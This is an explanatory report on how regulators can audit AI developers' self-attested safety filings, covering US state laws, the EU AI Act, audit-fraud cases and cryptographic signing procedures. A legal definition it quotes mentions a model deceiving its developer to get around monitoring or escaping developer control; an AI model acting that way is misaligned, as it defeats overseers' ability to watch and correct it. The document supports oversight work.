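# Auditing self-attested compliance reports from AI developers: how to prevent pre-signed and incomplete attestations

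## What AI developers report about themselves and how an attestation can fail

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly publish how they manage the worst risks of their models, summarise their own safety tests, and report serious incidents to the authorities. These reports are self-attested, meaning that the company itself vouches for what it says about its own conduct, as a taxpayer does on a tax return. For some years the larger AI developers published such material by choice. California made it a legal duty in January 2026 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, though many of the Illinois law's duties start a year later. In Europe, the AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, and the European Commission has had the power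 to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

A regulator who receives a self-attested compliance report has usually not seen the computers, test logs or internal messages behind it. The regulator has only the report and, sometimes, the name of a person who attests that it is accurate. The attestation gives little assurance if that person signed before the report was written or did not know whether it was true.

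### Reports, evidence and audits

A hypothetical company, Developer D, sends a regulator a report claiming that one of its models took 9 × 10^25 operations to train (an operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication), that the model passed its safety tests, and that no critical incident occurred. Below these claims, a named person at D signs a statement that the report is true and complete. This statement is the attestation. Accountants also use "attestation" to mean an outside examiner's report.

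Evidence is whatever would let someone else reach the same conclusions without taking D's word for them. It might be records of which jobs ran on which chips and for how long for the training figure, or the model's raw answers and the scoring code for the tests. A log that D's own engineers can edit is weaker evidence than an invoice from a cloud supplier with no stake in the result.

In an audit, someone who did not write the report checks it against the evidence. The auditor can work in two directions, which catch different faults. In vouching, the auditor starts from an item in the report and looks for its source records, for example by taking the figure of 9 × 10^25 and asking for the logs that add up to it. In tracing, the auditor starts from the source records and looks for each one in the report, for example by listing every long job on D's machines and asking where it appears in the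 figure. An auditor who only vouches can confirm every number in D's filing and still miss a training run that the filing leaves out, because vouching only checks items that are in the filing.

Two other common techniques are reconciliation and re-performance. In a reconciliation, the auditor compares D's total with independent records, such as those invoices, and explains every difference. In a re-performance, the auditor runs the safety test again instead of reading D's account of it.

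Assurance is the degree of confidence that an independent examination justifies. An auditor who read D's summary and questioned its staff can offer a little assurance, and one who reran the tests can offer much more. An attestation alone offers none in this sense, however senior the signer, because the signer works for the company. It is useful because it identifies a person who must answer for the report and so has a reason to check it before signing.

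### Who must file what

The three state laws apply to the same narrow group. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). A frontier developer is anyone who trains or sets out to train one. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* notes that California uses the same two thresholds, and Illinois does too.

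D's figure is 90 percent of the computing threshold, so whether the state duties apply to it largely depends on the first claim in its filing. If the figure is right, and D neither has nor plans a larger model, none of the duties apply. But if D left out a little over 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, about a ninth of what it reported, the model is a frontier model and the duties apply.

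Most of the filings concern catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several listed behaviours, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Roughly, a critical safety incident occurs when such a harm happens, when someone is injured because of a loss of control or because the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) were stolen or tampered with, or when a model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This definition is narrow enough that, under the New York and Illinois wording, D could truthfully report no critical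 incident after thieves copied its weights, provided nobody was harmed.

The table's California entries come from Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* and, for incidents, from the neighbouring section on CounselStack. The New York entries combine the statute with the National Law Review's account of the state's filing guidance. The Illinois entries combine the National Law Review's summary of the signed Act with an earlier version, the engrossed bill, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The EU entry follows Martino Lena's (2026) opinion piece on enforcement, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*.

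| Law | Filing | Who | When | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days | Own website |
| California SB 53 | Transparency report | Frontier developers; large ones add risk assessments and results | Before or at release of a new or substantially modified model | Own website |
| California SB 53 | Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Office of Emergency Services |
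| California SB 53 | Critical incident report | Frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework and transparency report | As in California | As in California | Own website |
| New York RAISE Act | Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Within 30 days of each quarter's end, or on another schedule the office agrees to | DIGIT, an office of the Department of Financial Services |
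| New York RAISE Act | Critical incident report | Frontier developers | Within 72 hours | DIGIT |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure statement (identity, owners, contacts) | Large frontier developers | By 1 January 2027; again every two years, on transfer of the model, or on a material change | DIGIT |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety framework | Large frontier developers | From 1 January 2028; then as in California | Own website |
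| Illinois SB 315 | Transparency report | As in California | Before or at release | Own website |
| Illinois SB 315 | Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical incident report | Frontier developers | Within 72 hours | The same agency and the Attorney General |
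| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | From 1 January 2027 | The same agency |
| Illinois SB 315 | Outside audit report | Large frontier developers | Yearly from 1 January 2028; out within 30 days of receipt | Own website, the agency and the Attorney General |
| All three states | Emergency notice | Frontier developers | Within 24 hours of discovering an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | A suitable authority, such as the police |
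| EU AI Act | Documentation on general-purpose models | Their providers | When the Commission demands it | The Commission, through its AI Office |

The emergency notice is required in addition to the ordinary report. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), a developer that calls the police within a day under New York's rules must still report to the state within three days.

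Small differences in wording affect what counts as a complete report. California asks a developer to describe how it "approaches" each risk topic, while New York asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A New York official therefore has a stronger basis for calling a vague framework incomplete. In California, the developer sets its own timetable for the internal-use summaries and only has to inform the state, while in New York the state's office must agree to the timetable.

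D's filing does not match any one of these. The state statutes use the computing figure to decide who is covered, but they do not list it among the things a developer must report. The National Law Review advises developers to record their computing assumptions in a memorandum for their own files. The statutes also require a report when an incident occurs, but not a statement that none occurred. A regulator may therefore receive nothing from a company that puts its own computing figure just under the threshold.

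Europe relies more on the voluntary Code of Practice. Providers who sign it are presumed to comply with the Act. The Code specifies the stages of a model's development at which providers must disclose information, but Martino Lena argues that it lets them decide what is relevant and how to describe it, so they can meet the requirements while disclosing little. Her best example is OpenAI's system card (the safety document published with a model) for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous request in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success at the task, in effect assuming that the model could have done it. This choice is cautious, and OpenAI disclosed it to some extent. But a company that counted refusals as failures would get a more reassuring result from the same answers, and D's "passed its safety tests" could rest on either rule.

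### Who has to sign

The state laws' filing provisions do not require a named person at the developer to certify that a report is true. California's incident report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It does not require a signature, and neither do the provisions on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries.

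New York comes a little closer. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires three named contacts, who are responsible for receiving the government's inquiries but don't have to vouch for anything. According to the National Law Review, anyone registering a large developer on the state's portal must also confirm that they are authorized to act for the company. A person can truthfully confirm this without having read the filing.

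Illinois's engrossed bill requires the lead outside auditor to sign the audit report, "certifying the results of the audit", but doesn't require a matching signature from anyone inside the company. In Europe, providers who sign the Code of Practice promise to work in a certain way, but their signature doesn't certify the contents of any particular report. Martino Lena does not discuss who, if anyone, signs the documents that reach the Commission.

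The states prohibit false or misleading statements instead of requiring a certification. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) bars a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. It also bars a large frontier developer from making one about whether it follows its own framework. Good-faith statements are exempt if they were also reasonable under the circumstances. The wording in California and Illinois is almost identical.

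That prohibition is backed by fines, but unlike an attestation, it binds the company and doesn't require any individual to check the facts before the report is submitted. Its subject is also limited, and a wrong figure for training operations is not obviously a statement about catastrophic risk. A company that uses the figure to show it has no frontier model would presumably argue that the prohibition does not apply to it. New York separately penalises false information in the disclosure statement.

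The forms could require more than the statutes do. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page sends developers to an online portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries, and a portal can require a declaration before submission whether or not the law mentions one. New York's office prescribes the form and contents of the disclosure statement and, as Mondaq notes, can make rules, so it could probably require a signed certification in the statement without new legislation.

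### The reasoning behind SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper whose lead writer was Scott Singer, explains why a state would base a safety law on what companies say about themselves. AI changes so fast that a legislature that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to soften this "evidence dilemma" by producing evidence. Companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the law empowers government bodies to verify their claims. According to the paper, this "trust but verify" approach was first outlined in the earlier California Report on Frontier AI Policy.

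The argument is reasonable, since a detailed test written into law in 2025 would be obsolete by now. But it only works if developers' reports are also verified, and California's filing provisions are much more developed on reporting than on verification. The state must review the incident reports it receives. A developer must state how far outside evaluators took part in its assessments, but it may answer that they took no part. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records law, so journalists and rival researchers cannot check them instead. Ziosi and colleagues concede part of this, writing that California still has to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. (One of them has since joined the California office that receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic,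 which has to file them.) Illinois has done more to provide for verification by requiring a yearly outside audit.

Until such checking exists, a false or empty report also gives legislators bad data for future rules. The law collects these reports to help them write better ones.

### Six ways an attestation can fail

Suppose D's regulator does demand a signature. It can still go wrong in six ways, and the remedies differ.

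D's chief executive is about to travel, so she signs the last page on Monday and her staff fill in the three claims on Thursday. This is a pre-signed attestation, because she signed before there was anything to vouch for. Frequent routine filings can make this tempting. On the default schedules, a large developer subject to all three state laws would owe twelve internal-use summaries a year. The concern is based on cases from other fields and applies to AI developers by analogy. A signing procedure that makes a signature impossible or void until the text is final can prevent this failure almost completely. An audit is a poor substitute because the auditor arrives afterwards and may find a document that looks normal.

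The same kind of procedure deals with a report that someone changed after signing. For example, a chief executive might do everything right and approve the statement "passed its safety tests with one exception", but someone deletes "with one exception" before the filing reaches the regulator. Transparency reports are especially vulnerable to this because developers publish them on their own websites and can edit them there. A regulator therefore needs a way to verify that the page it reads is the one the signer saw.

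A report is incomplete if it omits something its rules require, even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose D used 9 × 10^25 operations in the original training run and another 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, but reported only the first number. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. If the form specified "operations in the original run", D's answer is accurate and the wording of the form is at fault. If it specified the total, the answer is false as well as incomplete. Procedural checks, such as a form that rejects blank fields, can catch some omissions, but not a training run that nobody mentioned. To find one, an auditor has to trace from the machine records to the report.

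Some omissions are lawful. All three states let a developer redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes if it keeps the full text for five years and describes and justifies the redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows. An auditor should treat a marked redaction quite differently from an unmarked omission. The states also accept a transparency report that forms part of a larger document, such as a system card, so the reader has to search that document for each required item. The Illinois bill makes the search easier by calling for machine-readable risk summaries.

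An attestation can also fail when the signer reads a finished, complete report but does not know whether it is true. D's chief executive sees the figure 9 × 10^25 and signs without knowing how her engineers arrived at it. The figure may well be right, which makes this failure hard to spot from the report alone. A procedure can require her to record what she examined and whom she asked, and an auditor can later compare that record with what she would have needed to know, but neither can make her pay attention. The state laws' exemption for good faith also requires that the statement was reasonable, so a company whose signer sincerely believed a figure that nobody had checked may not qualify.

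Reports also go out of date. D's filing could be correct on the day of signing and wrong two months later, after more fine-tuning has pushed the total past 10^26. New York requires developers to renew the disclosure statement whenever its information materially changes. The duty to update other reports is looser. In all three states, a developer that learns more about an incident after reporting it "may" file an amended report. A changed model needs a new transparency report only if the change is substantial, and the developer's own framework describes how it decides what is substantial. Regulators can put an expiry date on a signature and require a new one after defined events, but they need an audit to discover an event the company hasn't disclosed.

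The last failure is the deliberate lie. D's chief executive knows that the model failed a test, waits until the report is final, reads it carefully and signs on time. No signing procedure can catch her, because she has followed every step. The signature later shows who made the claim and when, which may deter some people from lying. To discover the lie, someone has to compare the claim with evidence that D could not rewrite, or run the test again.

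## Tying the signature to a finished report

In 2017, auditors at KPMG's firm in India signed off dozens of blank work papers while auditing a public company. A work paper is a document in the audit file that records what someone tested, the evidence they used and what they concluded. The person who did the work signs it, and someone more senior signs as reviewer. This team put placeholders in the file, signed them, and replaced them with the completed papers later, in many cases after the firm had issued its audit report. The software kept the original sign-off dates, so anyone who opened the file afterwards saw finished papers that seemed to predate the report.

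The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB, 2022) found that KPMG India knew its software let staff change a work paper without changing the sign-off date. The board, which oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States, including foreign audit firms, fined KPMG India $1 million, censured it and ordered it to review its quality controls. Sagar Pravin Lakhani, the partner in charge of the audit, had signed blank work papers and knew that members of his team were doing the same. The PCAOB fined him $75,000 and suspended him from working with registered audit firms for a year. According to Business Standard's *US audit regulator PCAOB imposes penalty of $1 million on KPMG India*, the firm responded that it had improved its quality controls.

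The PCAOB's announcement does not say how the practice was discovered. Anyone designing a control would want to know whether an inspector, a whistleblower or the firm itself noticed it. The extent of the practice is also unclear. In a blog post titled *KPMG India in a Million Dollar Settlement with PCAOB without any Fallout*, the Indian commentator Ghatak (2022) asks whether other partners at the firm did the same, and complains that the settlement leaves investors unable to tell whether the client's audit was sound.

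Developer D's travelling chief executive did what Lakhani's team did. Anyone who checks such a document later needs evidence other than the date written on it.

### Other signatures on unfinished work

India's National Financial Reporting Authority (NFRA) found much the same gap at MSKA & Associates, a member of the BDO network. NFRA's *Inspection Report 2023* (2025) explains that the firm's software let people change a work paper after the final sign-off without signing again, and kept no record of who had made the change or when. In one client's file, the inspectors found that the audit team had signed two blank templates for testing whether assets were still worth their recorded value. They also found large-scale changes to work papers after audit reports had been issued.

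MSKA's responses included cutting the time before it archives a file to 15 days. NFRA was rightly not satisfied, since people can still make unsigned changes during those 15 days. According to SightsIn Plus, NFRA has also criticised MSKA for not making sure partners signed again when an audit report changed after issue. Inspections sometimes lead to a fix. In a later report, reproduced by TaxGuru, NFRA credits an audit firm with changing its sign-off policy in response to the previous year's findings.

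Taxmann's *[Global Financial Insights] PCAOB Sanctions Audit Firm for Rule Violations* (2025) describes a firm whose software let staff sign off multiple papers at once, as preparer or reviewer, without opening each one. Some of those papers were blank forms, and others still held the previous year's work. Taxmann does not name the firm, but it was almost certainly EY Peru, because the violations and the $50,000 fine match the case that the PCAOB (2025) brought against Daniel Carpio Diaz, a former EY Peru partner, over his audit of a telecoms company's Peruvian subsidiary for 2020. The PCAOB also barred Carpio from working with registered firms for at least three years. He settled without admitting or denying the findings, as King & Spalding's *PCAOB Sanctions Audit Partner for Violations of PCAOB Rules and Standards* (2025) notes.

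A stricter program can make things worse by prompting people to sign for reviews they haven't done. At Adeptus Partners, a New York firm, the software treated a reviewer's signature as a required field. It showed error messages while work papers lacked one, and it would not archive the file until the messages were cleared. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Punishes NYC-Based CPA Firm and Managing Partner For ‘Substandard Audit Work’* quotes the PCAOB's finding that one partner regularly signed as reviewer to clear the messages, although he had not reviewed the papers.

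The date on a report is no more reliable than the signature if the firm can change it. Before a PCAOB inspection in 2016, people at KPMG Colombia altered the files of two audits and gave the altered versions to the inspectors. Staff backdated changes using administrative passwords that the firm had poorly controlled. The PCAOB barred three people and fined the firm $4 million, partly for widespread cheating on its training exams. In another case, an audit partner named Maughan added sign-off dates to papers he had created or changed months after the audits. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Punishes Audit Partner for Altering Workpapers, Thwarting Processes* reports that the dates made the papers look as though he had prepared them during the original audits.

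The problem occurs in elections as well as in accounting. After a vote, polling staff count the ballots, enter the totals on a result sheet and sign it. The election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), known as ODIHR, has reported that staff in several countries signed blank result sheets before the count. The signatures are supposed to show that several people, often from rival parties, agreed on the numbers. If they sign a blank sheet, whoever fills it in can choose the numbers.

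### What courts and auditors already require

Lawyers have dealt with a version of this problem for years. The parties to a large deal are rarely in one room when the last draft is ready, so it is convenient to collect signature pages in advance and attach them to the final text. In *Mercury Tax Group v HMRC* (2008), the English High Court considered a tax-avoidance scheme whose clients had signed incomplete drafts. Someone later attached the signature pages to the final versions, which differed from the drafts. The case was about search warrants, so the judge did not have to decide whether the documents were valid. But he took the view that the signature and text of a deed (a formal document with special signing rules) must be part of the same physical document at the moment of signing, and that nobody could simply move the signature to another version.

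English law firms responded by changing how they close deals remotely. In 2009, a working party of solicitors advised them to email the complete final document to anyone signing a deed, who would return the signed page together with that document. For ordinary contracts, the working party still allowed firms to collect signature pages in advance, as long as the signer approved the final text before anyone attached them.

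That exception makes sense for contracts but not for attestations. A contract is a promise, and a person can agree to be bound by terms that a trusted lawyer will finish negotiating. D's chief executive, however, is making a factual claim about a training run and its test results. If she signs before the figures exist, she can vouch for them only through her later "yes, go ahead", so the regulator should ask for that instead of the signature.

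Auditing standards also govern when a company's managers may vouch for their own accounts. Near the end of an audit, the managers give the auditor a letter of written representations confirming, for example, that they have handed over all the relevant records. ISA 580, the international standard, requires the letter's date to be as near as practicable to the date of the auditor's report, but not after it. Under the PCAOB's standard, managers should make their representations as of the date of the report. An earlier letter wouldn't cover later events that might change the accounts, such as a lawsuit or the collapse of a big customer. D's attestation should similarly come after the period it covers has ended and the last piece of evidence is in.

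An audit firm must assemble its final file within a fixed time after releasing its report. Anything added later must show its date, who prepared it and the reason for it, as the SEC, the US securities regulator, explained in an opinion upholding sanctions against the audit firm Kabani & Company. The time limit used to be 45 days, and CPA Practice Advisor's *Three Accounting Firms Got in Trouble for Breaking PCAOB Rules* reports that one small firm, Goldman & Co., was still altering papers weeks after its deadline in May 2023. The PCAOB has since cut the limit to 14 days. A file can still change after the deadline, but a reader should be able to see which parts were added late and whom to ask about them.

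The Federal Audit Clearinghouse, a US government website, comes closest to what an AI regulator might want. Universities, charities, cities and other bodies that spend at least $1 million of federal grant money in a year (the current threshold) must have an audit and file it there. The filer enters the data and uploads the audit report, and the website checks the submission for errors. Once it passes, the filer locks it, and only then can anyone certify it. The outside auditor certifies first. A senior official of the organisation then certifies that the information is accurate and complete, and submits the filing.

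The order of these steps matters more than the technology. A finance director about to go on holiday cannot certify an unfinished filing, because the site only offers the certification once the filing is locked. But the lock is a feature of one agency's software, so outsiders have to trust that the agency enforces it and that no administrator can reopen a filing unnoticed, as administrators could at KPMG Colombia. Cryptography can remove most of the need for that trust.

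### From a draft to a signed filing

Suppose D's regulator builds a portal and requires D to attest to a quarterly report. D's staff finish their draft in July, two weeks after the second quarter ends.

The portal first validates the report by checking that the file opens, the dates fall in the right quarter, the sub-totals add up and no required field is blank. It should not ask for a signature at this stage. The Adeptus Partners example shows the risk of making a signature one of the items people must supply to clear an error message.

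The next step is the content freeze, in which D declares the report final and the software saves a copy that nobody can edit. The freeze must also cover all the attachments. If the report reads "test results are on our website", D can still change those results after the freeze. D can either put everything into one package or include a list of the attachments with a digest of each.

A digest is a short value that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, always produces a digest of 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits, however long the file is. The same file always gives the same digest, but deleting "with one exception" from D's report gives a completely different one.

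Many files share each digest, because there are more possible files than digests, but nobody knows a practical way to find two that match under SHA-256. To match the digest of an existing report, an attacker would have to try around 2^256 files, or about 10^77. The attack is easier for someone who writes both versions. A dishonest employee at D could look for any harmless report and any false one that happen to match, show the first to the chief executive and file the second. This takes only about 2^128 attempts, or 3 × 10^38, which is still impractical. But in 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same digest under SHA-1, an older method then still in wide use. A regulator should therefore specify the method instead of leaving the choice to the company.

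D sends the regulator the digest but not the report. The regulator records the time of receipt and sends back a challenge value, a long random number that it has never used before. It links this number to the digest and accepts the number for, say, 48 hours.

Now the chief executive reads the report. She may have seen earlier drafts, so it helps if the software marks what has changed since the last one she read. She then signs. A digital signature is a calculation that uses a secret number, the signing key, which only she should have. Anyone with the matching public key can check the result without being able to produce it. If h is the digest, c the challenge value and a the wording of her attestation with her name and position, she signs all three together:

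signature = Sign(key, h, c, a)

Changing any of the three breaks the signature. Because each challenge value belongs to one digest, she also cannot select forty reports and approve them with one click, as the staff at EY Peru could with their work papers. (The software could still chain forty approvals behind one button, so the regulator would have to test it or supply its own.)

D then files the report and the signature. The regulator calculates the digest of the file it received and compares it with the one D sent at the freeze. It also verifies the signature with the chief executive's public key and checks that the challenge value is correct and has not expired. If D's staff have changed even a comma since the freeze, the digests differ and the regulator rejects the filing.

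This would have defeated the practice at KPMG India, although it wouldn't have prevented anyone from signing a blank page. D could freeze an empty file, obtain a challenge value for it and have the chief executive sign. But her signature would match only the empty file. If D then sent the completed report, the check would fail, and if D sent the empty one, the regulator would have an empty report signed by her.

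Any later change, however small, needs a new freeze, digest, challenge value and signature. This is a nuisance, and people responsible for filing on time will look for ways around it. The best way to limit the temptation is to circulate drafts early and freeze the report late. For corrections after filing, the regulator can follow the audit rule and accept a separate signed amendment that gives its date, author and reason, while the original stays on record.

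### Proving when someone signed

It may seem unnecessary for the regulator to send out random numbers as well. An ordinary digital signature already depends on the digest of the file, so the text must have existed when the chief executive signed it, and some services can attach a reliable time to a file.

A timestamping service receives a file's digest, adds the current time and signs the two together. Anyone can later verify that a file with that digest existed by that time. The service doesn't have to see the file, and D cannot set the service's clock. Maughan could not have used a timestamp to make a new paper look months old.

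But a file may be much older than its timestamp. Suppose that in January D's chief executive signs four complete quarterly reports, each stating that no critical incident occurred in its quarter. The signatures are valid, and nobody changes the text afterwards. In July, her staff obtain a timestamp for the second-quarter report and file it. The timestamp correctly shows that the signed report existed in July, but nothing in the file shows that it already existed in January, before the second quarter began.

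This attestation was pre-signed with its full text already in place. A timestamp shows the latest date she could have signed it, but the regulator needs to know the earliest. Kidnappers solve the same problem by photographing a hostage with that day's newspaper. The photograph shows that the hostage was alive that day, because nobody could have had the front page a week earlier.

The challenge value shows that the chief executive signed after the report was finished. The regulator generates it in July, after receiving the digest of the final report, so she could have included it in a January signature only by guessing. If the value is 128 bits long, a guess has one chance in about 3 × 10^38 of being right. Her January signature lacks the value, so the regulator rejects it.

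With both in place, the regulator can narrow down when she signed. Suppose D's digest arrives at 10:02 on 14 July, the regulator sends the challenge value at 10:03, and the signed report arrives at 16:45 on 15 July. The regulator then knows, without relying on D's clocks or records, that the text was fixed by 10:02 on the 14th and that the chief executive's key produced the signature between 10:03 that day and 16:45 the next.

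The proof relies on the regulator. It fails if an official gives D the challenge values for the whole year in January to save time, or if the values follow a pattern that D can work out. It also fails if the system issues a challenge value before receiving the digest, because the chief executive could then sign several versions of the report and leave her staff to choose between them later.

Companies publish their transparency reports on their own websites, so there may be no official to issue a challenge value. A public source of random numbers could supply the value instead. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for instance, has run a "randomness beacon" that publishes a new number every minute. D would first register the digest of its report with an outside timestamping service and then include the beacon's next number in the signature. The order matters too, because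 a beacon number alone shows only that someone signed after a certain minute, and D might have frozen the text even later.

### Keeping a public record

D could follow all these steps and still quietly replace the report on its website a month later. A reader who downloaded the first version could prove the change, but most readers don't keep copies. The regulator could also lose the original or replace it under pressure.

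A public log guards against both. For each filing, it would list the digest, the challenge value, the signer's name and position, the signature, and when the report was frozen and received. The reports themselves can stay confidential where the law allows it. Anyone who has a copy of a report can calculate its digest and look for it in the log. For this to work, D has to publish a fixed, downloadable file, because even a layout change to an ordinary web page would change its digest.

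If a report is confidential, D also adds a long random number to the file before the freeze and reveals it only to people entitled to read the report. Without this number, an outsider could work out the contents of a short form, which may have only a few thousand plausible versions, by calculating the digest of each version and seeing which appears in the log.

The log must also be hard to rewrite. The usual design comes from Certificate Transparency, a system that records the certificates browsers use to identify websites. The log's operator combines the entries in pairs and calculates a digest of each pair, then does the same with the resulting digests until one is left. That last digest depends on every entry, so if the operator deletes or alters an old filing, it changes, and anyone who noted down the earlier one can tell. A checker can also quickly confirm that a filing is in the log,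 using only about 20 digests for a log of a million entries.

A dishonest operator could keep two logs and show one to journalists and the other to the company. Several independent parties, such as universities or other states' regulators, can prevent this by regularly comparing the latest digests they have received. For the few companies that the state laws cover, it might be enough for the regulator to publish the latest digest in an official gazette every week.

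### Why a green tick on a PDF is not enough

Most companies would expect to sign a report as a PDF. PDF readers show a message, often with a green tick, if the signature is valid and nobody has changed the document. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum have repeatedly shown that these messages can be wrong.

In 2019, Vladislav Mladenov and colleagues tested 22 desktop PDF viewers. In 21 of them, they could change a signed document or forge a signature without triggering a warning. Software companies fixed the faults, but Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann (2021), in *Shadow Attacks*, got around the fixes and altered what readers saw in signed documents in 16 of 29 programs, including Adobe Acrobat. *Breaking the Specification*, another paper by the group that year, examined certified PDFs, which are signed documents in which the signer permits certain later changes, such as filling in a form.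 The more effective of the group's attacks could change the visible content in 15 of 26 programs, and only two programs withstood every attack they tried.

Several companies have since issued more fixes, so the counts are weak evidence about today's software. But three rounds of attacks in three years are a good reason for a regulator not to rely on what a PDF reader displays. In the procedure above, the regulator instead calculates the digest of the entire file and compares it with the digest from the freeze. A file that someone altered after signing fails that check even if the PDF reader shows the signature as valid.

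An unaltered file can still look different on two computers, for example because it loads an image from the internet. The chief executive might then see one number and the regulator another, even though the digests match. A regulator can prevent most of these differences by accepting only simple formats. PDF/A, a version of PDF for archives, forbids scripts and requires the file to contain its own fonts. For figures such as D's 9 × 10^25 operations, a plain data file would be even better.

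### Borrowed keys and unread reports

All this shows that someone used the chief executive's key to sign a finished report. It doesn't show that the someone was her.

MSKA & Associates used scanned signatures on a checklist that several people had to sign before the firm took on a client. The signatures all carried the same date, though some of the signers worked in different cities. NFRA concluded that a scanned signature was not reasonable evidence that its owner had done any work. MSKA said it would collect approvals by email from then on, which is an improvement only if people do not share their inboxes.

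A signing key is harder to copy than a scanned signature. The chief executive can keep it on a small device that never releases it and that works only with her PIN or fingerprint. But if she gives her assistant the device and the PIN, the assistant can produce signatures indistinguishable from hers. Requiring a fingerprint makes this harder because she has to be present, but she can still sign without reading the report herself. A regulator could make lending a key an offence in itself and require the signer to confirm each filing in a short video call. The calls might be affordable for a dozen or so large developers, though they would be impractical for millions of tax returns.

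The harder problem is a signer who is present but doesn't read the report. Employees of American banks signed huge numbers of finished mortgage affidavits without reading them. D's chief executive has time to read her report during the 48 hours in which a challenge value remains valid, but she has no added reason to do so. The portal can record when she opened the file and when she signed, which may help an auditor. If she signed a 60-page report eleven seconds after opening it, she did not read it. An hour between the two times would not prove that she read it, because she may have been doing something else.

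The procedure also takes time, which matters most for incident reports due within 72 hours. Freezing the report, getting a challenge value and signing take minutes if everything works, but the portal may be down or the chief executive may be on a plane. A regulator should therefore let the company name a deputy in advance, with the deputy's own key, and should extend the deadline when its own system fails. But a developer should send the 24-hour notice of an imminent danger to life at once, even if it is unsigned and incomplete, and attest to the facts in the full report that follows.

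## Making missing information visible

Developer D planned 40 safety tests for its model. It completed 31, never ran five and abandoned four partway through. Its report accurately describes the 31 completed tests, all of which the model passed, but leaves out the other nine. The chief executive reads the report after the content freeze and signs it.

A regulator who later learns about the nine tests will find it hard to make a case against D, because the report contains no false statement. If D had claimed a pass on a test that the model failed, the regulator could compare the claim with the test log. Instead, the regulator has to argue that D owed readers the missing information, or that the 31 passes misled them without it. D can answer that it never claimed to have listed every test it planned.

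### Why an omission is hard to challenge

The American investor Moab Partners lost a case on this point against Macquarie Infrastructure, which owned a business that stored fuel oil, including a heavy type with a sulphur content of nearly 3 percent. In 2016, the UN's shipping agency adopted a limit of 0.5 percent for ships' fuel from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018, it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, and its share price fell 41 percent. Moab sued, arguing that federal rules required companies to disclose known trends of this kind.

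In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that the anti-fraud rule Moab relied on prohibits false statements and half-truths, but not pure omissions. In a pure omission, the company says nothing on the subject, even if another rule required it to speak. Business Law Today's *The Dog That Didn't Bark* (2024) quotes the court's comparison of a child who keeps quiet about eating a whole cake with one who tells his parents he had dessert.

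The court contrasted this rule with a section of the Securities Act of 1933 that prohibits omitting a fact "required to be stated therein" from a registration statement, the document a company files before selling securities to the public. Under that wording, the omission is itself the violation, even if it makes no statement misleading.

The decision only limits private lawsuits under one securities rule, so it does not govern AI reports. But the AI laws could leave a similar gap. California prohibits false and misleading statements and, in the text on Public.Law, asks large developers for "summaries" of their risk assessments and the results, which by definition leave things out. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers who sign the Code to give the Commission's AI Office "all results" of model evaluations relevant to understanding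 the systemic risks, plus at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Even this might not cover D's five unrun tests, which have no results.

A form can reveal missing tests by requiring developer D to report how many tests it planned, completed, abandoned and never ran. If D planned 40 tests, completed 31, abandoned 4 and never ran 5, its chief executive must either report those numbers or sign a false statement.

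### What a blank can mean

A fixed list of required fields lets an official notice a gap without knowing anything about the company, but this only helps if someone acts on the gap. The European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* already includes such a list, the Model Documentation Form, which AI developers can use.

The form that US federal employees use to choose a health plan asks whether they already have other cover, because anyone covered by another plan in the federal programme isn't eligible for more. TIGTA, the Treasury inspector that audits the US tax agency (the Internal Revenue Service, or IRS), examined how the IRS handled its own employees' paper forms in *Review of Controls Over Health Benefit Elections* (2015). The IRS had processed forms that left the question blank, including 23 in a random sample of 99 from new staff and the yearly enrolment season, and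 10 in another sample of 64 about changes in the family.

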